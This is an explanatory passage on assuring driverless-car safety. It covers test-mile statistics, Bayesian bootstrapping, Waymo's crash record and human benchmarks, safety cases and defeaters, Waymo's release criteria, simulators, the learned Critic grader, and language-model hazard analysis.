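TCAS can prevail safely partly because both aircraft carry it and usually have free space above or below. A car cannot coordinate with a child or a cyclist, and it may hit somebody else if it swerves. Auto GCAS has to avoid the ground, which does not move, while a car has to predict what people will do. A car's guard also usually relies on learned perception, which may fail in the same scene as the planner's perception.

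Aircraft crews also train for these conflicts, though not always well. The Tupolev crew had taken a TCAS course but could not practise in a simulator because none of those available had TCAS. Most drivers get no comparable training, and a robotaxi passenger may be on their first ride. An override that works for a fighter pilot may therefore give a passenger very little control.

Unlike an airliner, a car can stop while people work out which instruction is right. On a quiet city street, the designers could let either the person or the machine stop the car and require both to agree before it continues. This would prevent many of the errors that the other rules permit, though it would also cause some needless stops. The rule would be dangerous on a freeway or a level crossing. In front of a fire station, it would let one nervous passenger hold up a fire engine, so responders would still need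 the power to make the car move.

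## What test miles and crash records can prove

Overrides, monitors and remote workers can make a driverless car safer. The most direct way to find out how often it will still hurt someone is to let it drive and count its crashes. This works well for common crashes but badly for rare ones, including the fatal crashes that people care about most.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small chance λ of a fatal crash in every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs enough miles that a car with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing them without a fatal crash:

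e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to US roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough.

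A confidence level of 95% means that a car as dangerous as the average driver would have failed the test 19 times out of 20. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the car is safer than people.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because a single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet about as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for its death rate to be estimated to within 20%. About 96 people would die over that distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates in the billions rely on a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the approximation is reasonable for 96 deaths, and the 275 million figure does not use it.

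The assumption of independence is more doubtful. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent, consecutive failures require more testing than the same number spread out. Waymo's cars share their software and sometimes entered closed lanes in clusters, so a million of their miles may provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

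### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft have a far stricter target. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type. A type makes between 100 million and a billion flights in that time, so Bloomfield and Rushby put the limit at about one failure per billion flight hours. By the formula above, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

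At an average of 30 mph, US drivers have about one death every three million hours, so the aviation target is more than 300 times stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect something similar from driverless cars. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be nowhere near enough. Showing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo's cars drive roughly 50 million miles a quarter without a human driver, so at that rate they would need well over a century.

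Aviation regulators do not ask for such a test. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western regulators accept evidence of rigorous development practices in place of statistics about design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good production and independent checks, including statistical testing, although the individual systems it assesses usually have less extreme targets.

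### Starting from prior confidence

Bayesian inference can combine what engineers know about a design with test results. It starts with a probability based on that knowledge and updates it as results come in. But it normally requires an initial probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those initial probabilities.

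In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend, such as 95% confidence that a system has no faults. They then calculate the worst result consistent with that statement. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, with this prior confidence, n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. Without prior knowledge, the chance of another n hours without a failure is only about 50–50.

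A simplified version shows where the extra hours come from. Let θ be the prior probability that the system has no faults, and suppose that if it has any, it fails at an unknown rate q. After n hours without a failure, the probability of m more is:

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−q(n+m))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−qn)]

A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up during the test, and one that causes very rare failures will probably not show up in the next 10n hours either. The worst case lies in between. With θ at 95% and m equal to 10n, it is about one failure every 4n hours, and the formula gives a 96% chance of no failure. This worst-case chance falls to 60% if θ is 50%, and to 16% if θ is 10%. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the prior confidence.

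Bootstrapping applies this calculation in stages. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few aircraft are in service. With the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can justify that much flying, and the first year's experience can then justify up to a million hours in the next stage. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) described a similar process in six-month steps.

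To work out how fast a fleet can grow under this approach, Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation before the risk of a mishap exceeds an accepted limit. A larger fleet reaches the horizon sooner. For example, if 1,000 cars drive 50 million miles in a year without a mishap, and that record supports another 500 million miles, the same fleet could continue for ten years before reaching the horizon, while a fleet of 10,000 would reach it in one year.

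### Why the prior is hard to justify for a learned driver

Engineers can be 95% confident that conventional software has no faults if they have examined its design thoroughly and similar systems have good records. They cannot examine a learned driver in the same way, and they already know that its perception is sometimes wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* accepts that driving software cannot be expected to be free of faults. θ is therefore close to zero, and the tenfold gain disappears.

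An assessor can instead make the weaker claim that the failure rate is probably below some target. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider an assessor who, before road testing, is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The required distance is short because the odds only have to rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the car must drive 476 million miles without a death, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

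So reducing the test miles requires a prior belief much stronger than the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems without machine learning could justify that belief, since engineers can verify them. But a car's safety subsystem usually needs machine learning for perception. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the particular car it guards.

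In the talk summary *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman objects that bootstrapping puts the public at risk. He argues that an early period without mishaps does not justify further testing on public roads, and that gradual releases of software updates have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that he accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start and the estimate falls with experience.

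Koopman goes further in his own summary and also rejects bootstrapping from a claim that the system is "probably perfect". He prefers to base each expansion on the strength of the whole safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is convincing for an aircraft whose makers have earned the prior confidence. But nobody has yet established that the initial risk from a learned driver is tolerable, and pedestrians share that risk without having agreed to it.

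Waiting for certainty before deploying self-driving cars isn't practical. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, expect companies to deploy before they have enough crash data. They would accept this if the company has done as much testing as is practical, has sound engineering and a strong safety culture, and commits to acting on what it learns once the cars are on the road.

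### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's number, but that number applies to a car that does not change and has had no fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

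The evidence on injuries is much stronger.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |

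The rates and differences come from Waymo, and the intervals come from a rough calculation that treats the human rate as exact. Waymo's totals imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had 1,024. Because the 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, a few more would change it noticeably, but even nine would be far below the 58 expected of human drivers.

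The results have been fairly stable. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the reduction in serious injuries was 85% after about 56 million miles. It was 92% in Waymo's edition covering 170 million miles and 94% after 220 million, as Waymo (2026) reported in June. The reduction in all injury crashes was 82% in each of the last three editions. Each total includes the earlier miles, so the figures do not independently confirm one another.

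Waymo produced most of this research itself. *Traffic Injury Prevention* published its comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles after peer review, which covered the method and those results but not each later update. Outsiders can check the updates because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash, which it also has to report to NHTSA. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analysed the federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year as the company put more cars on the road.

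The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead of police reports. A peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles found that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In a later study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The small difference between those two figures suggests that newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

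### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers begin with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts usually have more crashes.

NHTSA estimates that police never record 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, so any unrecorded human crashes in those categories would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

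Waymo must report even minor contact that causes damage. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all these reports with police records would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

The benchmark also has to be based on crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi fleet's rate includes each of its own crashed cars. In 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

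Even when the human benchmark is carefully built, it affects the percentage by which Waymo appears to reduce crashes. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, so the difference is not large. Yet its rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and only 65% below it in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

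The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is therefore a good measure of whether replacing current driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful and competent driver.

### New software and new places

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases, which gives more precise averages but can hide a bad release. For example, its record mixes miles from the August 2025 release that made cars pass stopped school buses with miles from all the others.

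If a release stays in use for six weeks and the fleet drives four million miles a week, the release covers 24 million miles. At Waymo's average rates, the expected totals over that distance are about 16 injury crashes and 0.25 serious crashes. If the release doubled both rates, the company would probably notice 32 injury crashes, but it would be very unlikely to notice that the expected number of serious crashes had risen to 0.5.

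Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence an assessor can carry over from one version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95% claim in their earlier example. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, so a small doubt about an update can cancel much of the value of past driving.

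The same calculation applies when a vehicle moves to another city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle completes 200 scenarios without failure in its new surroundings. Adding 1,000 successful scenarios from the old surroundings raises confidence from about 84% to 90%, but further old evidence adds little. Waymo's current record includes little or no driving in snow, and more miles in Phoenix won't show how well its vehicles handle it.

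### What other operators publish

Zoox and Tesla also claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times. To check such a claim, an outsider needs to know how many miles the cars drove without a person ready to intervene, and where. NHTSA requires every operator of an automated driving system to report crashes, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without that mileage. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has praised Waymo for publishing both crash data and mileage and said he hoped other companies would follow.

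A smaller fleet could produce useful evidence quite soon. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. About 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's injury crash rate is lower. Showing the same for serious-injury crashes would take about 14 million miles without one. The benchmark would be different for an operator on quieter streets, so where the miles are driven matters as much as how many there are.

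### What a crash record leaves out

Analysts have noted that the record contains little evidence about rare, severe crashes (Quartz, 2026). Waymo has tried to address this by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on Waymo's simulation and cover only crashes that people have caused, so they cannot show whether the software would cause new kinds of crashes.

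Crash rates also exclude dangerous or harmful behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child or delaying an ambulance. Waymo's comparison even leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, including any the car may have helped cause by forcing somebody else to swerve. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair, but neither side's figures include that harm.

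More detailed records would help. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that count a monitor's errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Recording that distinction is not simple, because when a monitor brakes, someone has to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

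### A low crash rate and an imminent hazard

In November 2026 the California DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard, although the company reported 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both can be correct because Waymo's figure is an average for surface streets only, while the DMV was judging what the company's cars did at closed freeway lanes.

Including freeways might not have changed the average much. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, of which 100,000 are beside freeway roadworks. Its rate of serious crashes there is 50 times the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, and elsewhere it matches Waymo's 0.01. The fleet would have about one serious crash near the roadworks and one everywhere else. Its overall rate would still be about 90% below the benchmark, even though the fleet would be extremely dangerous to road workers.

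A regulator also has to act on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The DMV could conclude that cars repeatedly entering work zones were a hazard without waiting for a death. Its finding does not undermine the evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries on city streets.

The most useful evidence for lifting the restriction would be how many lane closures the cars encounter and how many they handle correctly. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct responses in a row. The closures would have to resemble those the cars will meet later, and the software could not change significantly during the test.

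## Judgement in the safety case, by people and by machines

If Waymo's cars responded correctly to 3,000 closed lanes in a row, the California DMV would still have to decide whether those closures resembled the ones the cars will meet next. Engineers would argue that they did in a safety case, and somebody else would have to accept or reject the argument. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), Waymo's account of its own method, uses the definition of a safety case in UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. Under that definition, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Under the standard, the case should also be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", so its readers must be able to judge whether it is.

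### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi yields to pedestrians at crossings. Nobody can check this until the company says which crossings it means and how often the car may fail. The table shows an example of a small safety case, with invented numbers. The last column marks the steps that rest on human judgement.

| Part of the case | What it might contain | What a person has to judge |
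|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Within its operational design domain, the car fails to yield in fewer than one encounter in 100,000 | Whether that risk is tolerable |
| Argument | Engineers have identified the ways in which a car can fail to yield, and the car handles each of them | Which hazards count, and whether the list is complete |
| Evidence that the car detects people | Results on recorded scenes, sorted by light, weather and how much of the person is visible | Whether the recordings are representative |
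| Evidence that it predicts who will cross | Predictions compared with what the people then did | When someone at the kerb is "about to cross" |
| Evidence that it slows and waits | Track tests, simulations and road records | Whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones |
| Evidence that faults don't stop it yielding | Tests with failed sensors, and records from the runtime monitor | Whether the tests cover the faults that matter |
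| Remaining doubts | Known gaps, with reasons for accepting them | Whether the doubt is small enough |

The obvious hazard is that the car fails to detect someone. It could also yield to one child and set off before a second one follows, or stop so abruptly that a cyclist runs into it. It might stop correctly but hide the pedestrian from a driver in the next lane, who then hits them. Engineers have to decide whether that last collision belongs in a safety case about yielding. If they leave it out, they won't learn of the omission from any later test result.

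If the limit is one failure in 100,000 and each of 3,000 cars meets 50 pedestrians a day at crossings, the fleet could fail to yield about ten times a week and still meet the limit. Most of these failures would harm nobody, but engineers can't calculate how many the public should accept. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so somebody has to judge what the number should be.

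The evidence can look excellent and still be unrepresentative. Suppose the car fails to yield to one in 50 pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle but yields to almost everyone else. If one test encounter in 10,000 involves a hidden pedestrian, the overall failure rate is one in 500,000, a fifth of the limit. Beside a school, where one encounter in 100 might involve a hidden child, the rate is one in 5,000, or 20 times the limit. A test of 300,000 encounters would include only about 30 hidden pedestrians, and there is a 55% chance that the car would yield to all of them. If it did, the company could report enough encounters without a failure to support its claim with 95% confidence.

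A reviewer who notices the shortage of hidden pedestrians has found a defeater. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) describes defeaters as arguments or evidence that challenge a claim. *SmartGSN* (2024), a paper on a software tool for managing safety cases, also counts any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. The company can answer this defeater with more tests, narrow the claim to exclude streets beside schools at drop-off, or accept the doubt and record why. A determined reviewer can always think of another defeater, so somebody also has to decide when to stop looking.

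### The 4+1 principles

Researchers at the University of York summarised what many software safety standards have in common as four principles, and added a fifth about how much confidence is needed that the other four have been met. All five are harder to meet when a system learns its behaviour.

| Principle | At the pedestrian crossing | The gap that learning leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements address the software's part in each hazard | "Yield to anyone about to cross" | Nobody can specify completely what such a person looks like |
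| 2. The intent survives as engineers break the requirements down | Each component gets its own requirements for detecting, predicting or braking | Examples and scores replace many of the detailed requirements, and they may not express the intent |
| 3. The software satisfies its requirements | Tests and analysis show that the car yields | Success in one scene is weak evidence about a slightly different scene |
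| 4. Engineers identify and control hazardous behaviour that the design introduces | They search the design for unwanted side effects | A model may rely on the crossing's stripes to recognise pedestrians, and no line of code reveals this |
| +1. Confidence matches the risk | The highest-risk functions get the most rigorous checks | Engineers have no agreed amount of data or training that earns a given level of confidence |

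The first gap is the semantic gap that Burton and McDermid described, and it also affects the rest of the table. If the requirement omits people in wheelchairs, a car can satisfy it and still be dangerous to them.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines why safety arguments about learned systems are uncertain. It uses the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubt about whether the safety argument supports its conclusion, as distinct from the car's uncertainty about what it has detected. For example, a perception model may report 99% confidence that an object is a pedestrian, while an engineer doubts whether the model's confidence scores are reliable at night. Collecting more night-time recordings could reduce the engineer's doubt even if the model never changes.

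Burton and colleagues look for ways to bring learned systems up to the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They propose combining several extensions to existing methods, but expect the combination only to "go some way" towards closing the gaps. Their caution is sensible, because some extensions rely on judgements with the same weakness. For example, a team measuring how varied its training pictures are has to choose which kinds of variation to measure.

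### Three ways to look for defeaters

Engineers following SACE, York's guidance on autonomous systems, build the safety case in stages. They describe the surroundings in which the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, define how it can operate safely, and then derive requirements and check the design. A later stage covers what happens when the system leaves its intended surroundings. SACE's companion, AMLAS, covers the machine-learning component. Reviewers look for defeaters by checking the justification for each stage. In the crossing example, they might find that the description of the surroundings omits a school at drop-off time.

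That first description matters because later stages can be consistent with one another and still all share its omission. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects that York's assurance programme supported, in fields from driving to healthcare. Only one, on AI for an ambulance service, used a method to understand the wider system of people, tasks and organisations that the technology would join. At a pedestrian crossing, that system includes crossing guards, road crews and remote workers. The review suggests that engineers often start with the machine and may overlook hazards that arise around it, but the projects varied in purpose, so it does not show that the other 21 were unsafe.

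UL 4600 relies more on lists. It sets out topics that a safety case has to cover, along with common pitfalls, and requires an independent assessment, but it leaves the format to the company. The lists pass on experience from other teams, so a prompt about hidden pedestrians could alert a reviewer who would never have thought of them. They are less useful for a hazard that nobody has seen before. The standard also requires companies to monitor measures that could reveal a false claim after deployment, such as how often cars brake hard at crossings.

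Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes the search for defeaters part of the argument. Reviewers attach each defeater, or doubt, to the claim, evidence or step of reasoning that it challenges. A defeater can have its own supporting argument, and other reviewers can challenge it. The case is not finished until its authors have answered each defeater or explicitly accepted the remaining doubt. For example, a doubt that the recordings contain enough hidden pedestrians would stay attached to the detection evidence until someone answered or accepted it.

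Assurance 2.0 does the most of the three to keep a doubt from being lost, but somebody still has to think of the doubt. The lists in UL 4600 help with that, and a company can combine them with Assurance 2.0 because UL 4600 leaves the format open. Neither approach gives reviewers a way to tell how many defeaters they have missed.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review a release. Three concern engineering: system safety, cybersecurity and the checking of requirements. Six concern how the car is likely to drive, including its predicted collision rate, its compliance with road rules, its behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and whether it gets stuck. The last three cover how Waymo handles known bugs, manages remaining risks and monitors cars in service.

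Several of these apply to the claim about crossings. In collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive human driver in conflicts that other road users start. It records whether the system does better, worse or equally well in groups of scenarios, each with its own passing score. For road rules, engineers translate the law into testable requirements. A separate criterion covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. For this one, analysts collect notable events from all the other criteria and assess them qualitatively.

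Every criterion has an owner, who recommends a target and later reports on the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

Waymo combines the twelve results qualitatively to reach its final decision, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up such different risks into a single number. No criterion automatically outweighs the others, and one failed indicator seldom settles the matter, although single events have blocked deployments. The Safety Board can also approve a release with conditions. It can narrow the operational design domain, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage or decide how to divide the miles between cities.

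A limit on mileage is useful when the crash rate is uncertain. Suppose the board thinks a release will cause between 0.01 and 0.05 serious crashes per million miles. At four million miles a week, the upper rate would mean about one serious crash every five weeks. If the first phase is limited to 500,000 miles, the expected number of serious crashes in that phase is at most 0.025. The limit gives the company time to notice if the software is worse than predicted, though it doesn't make the software safer.

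The paper omits Waymo's numerical targets, so outsiders can follow this procedure but can't tell what result would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum benchmarks. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should make the case for deployment.

Waymo's August 2025 software release, which caused its cars to pass stopped school buses, came about three months after the paper. If Waymo followed the process it had described, the release passed a review that included compliance with road rules. The correction began to reach the fleet only six weeks after the first known violation, so gradual deployment and monitoring did not contain the problem quickly either. One defective release does not discredit the process, which may have stopped others that the public never heard about,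 but it shows that a review with twelve criteria can miss a clear violation of the law.

### Can a safety case become a sales pitch?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence, a form of confirmation bias. She also objects to writing a safety argument after the design is finished, when the argument can no longer do much to improve the design. Favarò and colleagues report her concern that diagrams in goal structuring notation (GSN), which arrange claims in a tree, may encourage this bias through their shape and by treating claims as independent.

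The best-known example of a safety case going wrong is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod review found that the people who wrote the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had left many hazards open or unclassified. The safety case may have done more harm than having none, because it gave people a reason to believe that somebody had dealt with the hazards.

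Waymo replies first that its safety case covers development as well as the finished product. Second, it has changed the format so that each table has columns for limitations and counter-arguments, besides claims, arguments and evidence. The team that writes the case is also separate from the people who run the tests. The owners of the tests check whether the team has described the tests correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

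These are useful precautions, but the counter-argument column is weaker than its name suggests. According to Favarò and colleagues, it records alternative approaches and why Waymo rejected them. An alternative way to test whether the car yields at crossings is not the same as evidence that it doesn't yield. Because the column is for rejected alternatives, any objection that succeeded has to go in the limitations column. The reviewers are independent of the teams they check, but they all work for a company that wants to release its software.

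Assurance 2.0 answers Leveson's criticism more directly because reviewers must try to defeat the case. A team could still treat this as a routine, write 40 weak defeaters, answer them all and appear thorough. A better sign of thoroughness would be a defeater that made the company change the car, collect more data or withdraw a claim.

It would also help to know whether experts reach the same verdict on the same case. A company could find out by giving two teams the same evidence and keeping them apart, but it would have to allow for agreement by chance. If each team accepts 90% of claims, they will agree on about 82% even if they decide at random, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only agreement beyond that level:

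κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the teams agree on 88% of claims, κ is (0.88 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.33, which is fairly poor even though 88% sounds good. Favarò and colleagues describe several layers of review in their 2025 paper but don't report how often the reviewers agreed. In their 2023 paper, they note that there is no agreed way to establish whether a safety case is credible. Without a shared standard, two experts may disagree because one has missed a problem or because they have different views of how much evidence is enough.

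### Simulators that choose the tests

People write and review the safety case, but they depend on machines for much of the evidence, partly because nobody could stage enough near-collisions with hidden pedestrians on a real street. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes Waymo's description of the Waymo World Model as a generative model for creating realistic simulations. With systems like this, Waymo can use a text prompt to turn a recorded scene into a snowy or night-time version and synthesise the camera and lidar data.

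Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that replaying recordings is insufficient because the other road users do what they did originally, however the simulated car drives. In closed-loop simulation they react to the car, which requires a judgement about how they would behave. If the simulated pedestrians always step back when a car fails to yield, the simulation will produce few collisions at crossings, and that result will depend more on the pedestrians' behaviour than on the car's.

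A simulator can also concentrate on scenes where the car is likely to fail. This finds faults faster but distorts the failure rate, so engineers have to give each run a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if the car fails in run i and 0 otherwise. The weight is p(xᵢ), how common that kind of scene is on real roads, divided by q(xᵢ), how often the simulator generates it.

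The earlier car fails to yield to one hidden pedestrian in 50. If half of 10,000 simulated encounters involve hidden pedestrians, the car will fail about 100 times, a raw rate of 1%. Only one real encounter in 10,000 involves a hidden pedestrian, so each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The corrected rate is one in 500,000, as before. But if hidden pedestrians are really ten times as common, the true rate is also ten times as high. Running more simulations can't show how common hidden pedestrians are, because that has to be measured on real roads.

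### A machine that grades the driver

Waymo's Critic reviews simulated driving and the millions of miles that the company's cars drive each week. It checks for safety, legal compliance, smoothness and comfort, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the driving system risks evaluating its own performance.

The Critic flags poor driving. Engineers use those cases to generate better behaviour for training the driving system, and the Critic then checks the fixes in simulation. It also helps provide the rewards and penalties for training in the simulator. This is efficient, but it creates a problem because the Critic isn't independent of the system it examines.

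Suppose that in a million crossings, the cars behave badly in 1,000, and the Critic catches 900 of them. The company trains the system until it no longer makes any of the 900 errors. The Critic now reports no bad crossings at all, but up to 100 remain. Before training, it missed one error in ten. Now it misses all those that are left, because training has removed only the ones it could recognise. (Some of the others may disappear as well if they have the same cause.)

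People can check for this by reviewing crossings that the Critic did not flag, but this soon becomes impractical as the missed errors get rarer. If 100 bad crossings remain in a million, a random sample of about 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing that sample at 20 seconds per crossing takes about 170 hours, which is feasible. If only one bad crossing remains in a million, the same chance of finding one requires a sample of about three million, which would take one person more than eight years of working time to review.

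It also helps to keep some human-graded examples out of training and use them to test the Critic. If people identify 200 bad crossings and the Critic catches 180, its miss rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%. That estimate is much more informative than a general assurance that the Critic is accurate, though it applies only to errors that people can recognise.

### Language models as safety analysts

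Companies can also use language models for the written part of assurance, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of hazard analysis. Engineers map who or what controls each part of a system, including its people. They then consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. At a crossing, a car might fail to brake, brake when that is dangerous, brake too early or too late, or release the brakes too soon. The method can find hazards that arise even when every component works, but it takes a lot of time.

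Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software that uses language models for parts of this work. They tested it against STPA models that engineers and researchers had built for real systems, and report high accuracy. The comparison is sensible, but it measures how well the tool reproduces what people had already found. If they missed a hazard, missing it too would not lower the tool's measured accuracy, and finding it might not raise it.

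A draft can also look right while omitting something important. *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark, tests language models on automotive hazard analysis against experts' work. In one example, a car is travelling through a city at 40 km/h, 33 metres behind another car doing 20 km/h. The expert identified the hazard that the car unexpectedly generates drive force on a downhill road and hits the car in front. The model described the same malfunction and collision but replaced the downhill road with a straight one and left out the distance.

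These details affect how the experts rate the danger, which depends partly on whether the people involved could still avoid harm. If the fault accelerates the car at 2 m/s², a 33-metre gap leaves about 3.6 seconds before the collision. A ten-metre gap would leave 1.4 seconds, which many drivers would find too short. The model's description fits both cases, so a reviewer working only from the draft could not rate the danger properly. An error like this is easy to overlook because every statement in the draft sounds plausible.

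*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI system for hazard analysis, treating the language model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it finds include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is emailed while errors are unresolved. The paper uses these hazards to derive 21 principles for the analysis and eight for the system around it, and ties each principle to a point in the software that enforces it. This could prevent many record-keeping failures, but enforcing a rule that every hazard must have a safety constraint will not reveal a hazard that the model never listed.

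Other tools work on the argument. *SmartGSN* mentions research in which GPT-4, an older language model, generated safety cases, and several attempts to find defeaters. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz tested a language model on two systems and found that it could identify known defeaters and plausible new ones. They present this as an initial result and as support for safety analysts. A list of suggested defeaters is worth having even if many are useless, because an engineer can reject a bad one in minutes. The greater danger is that an engineer who is given a long list will stop looking for defeaters that aren't on it.

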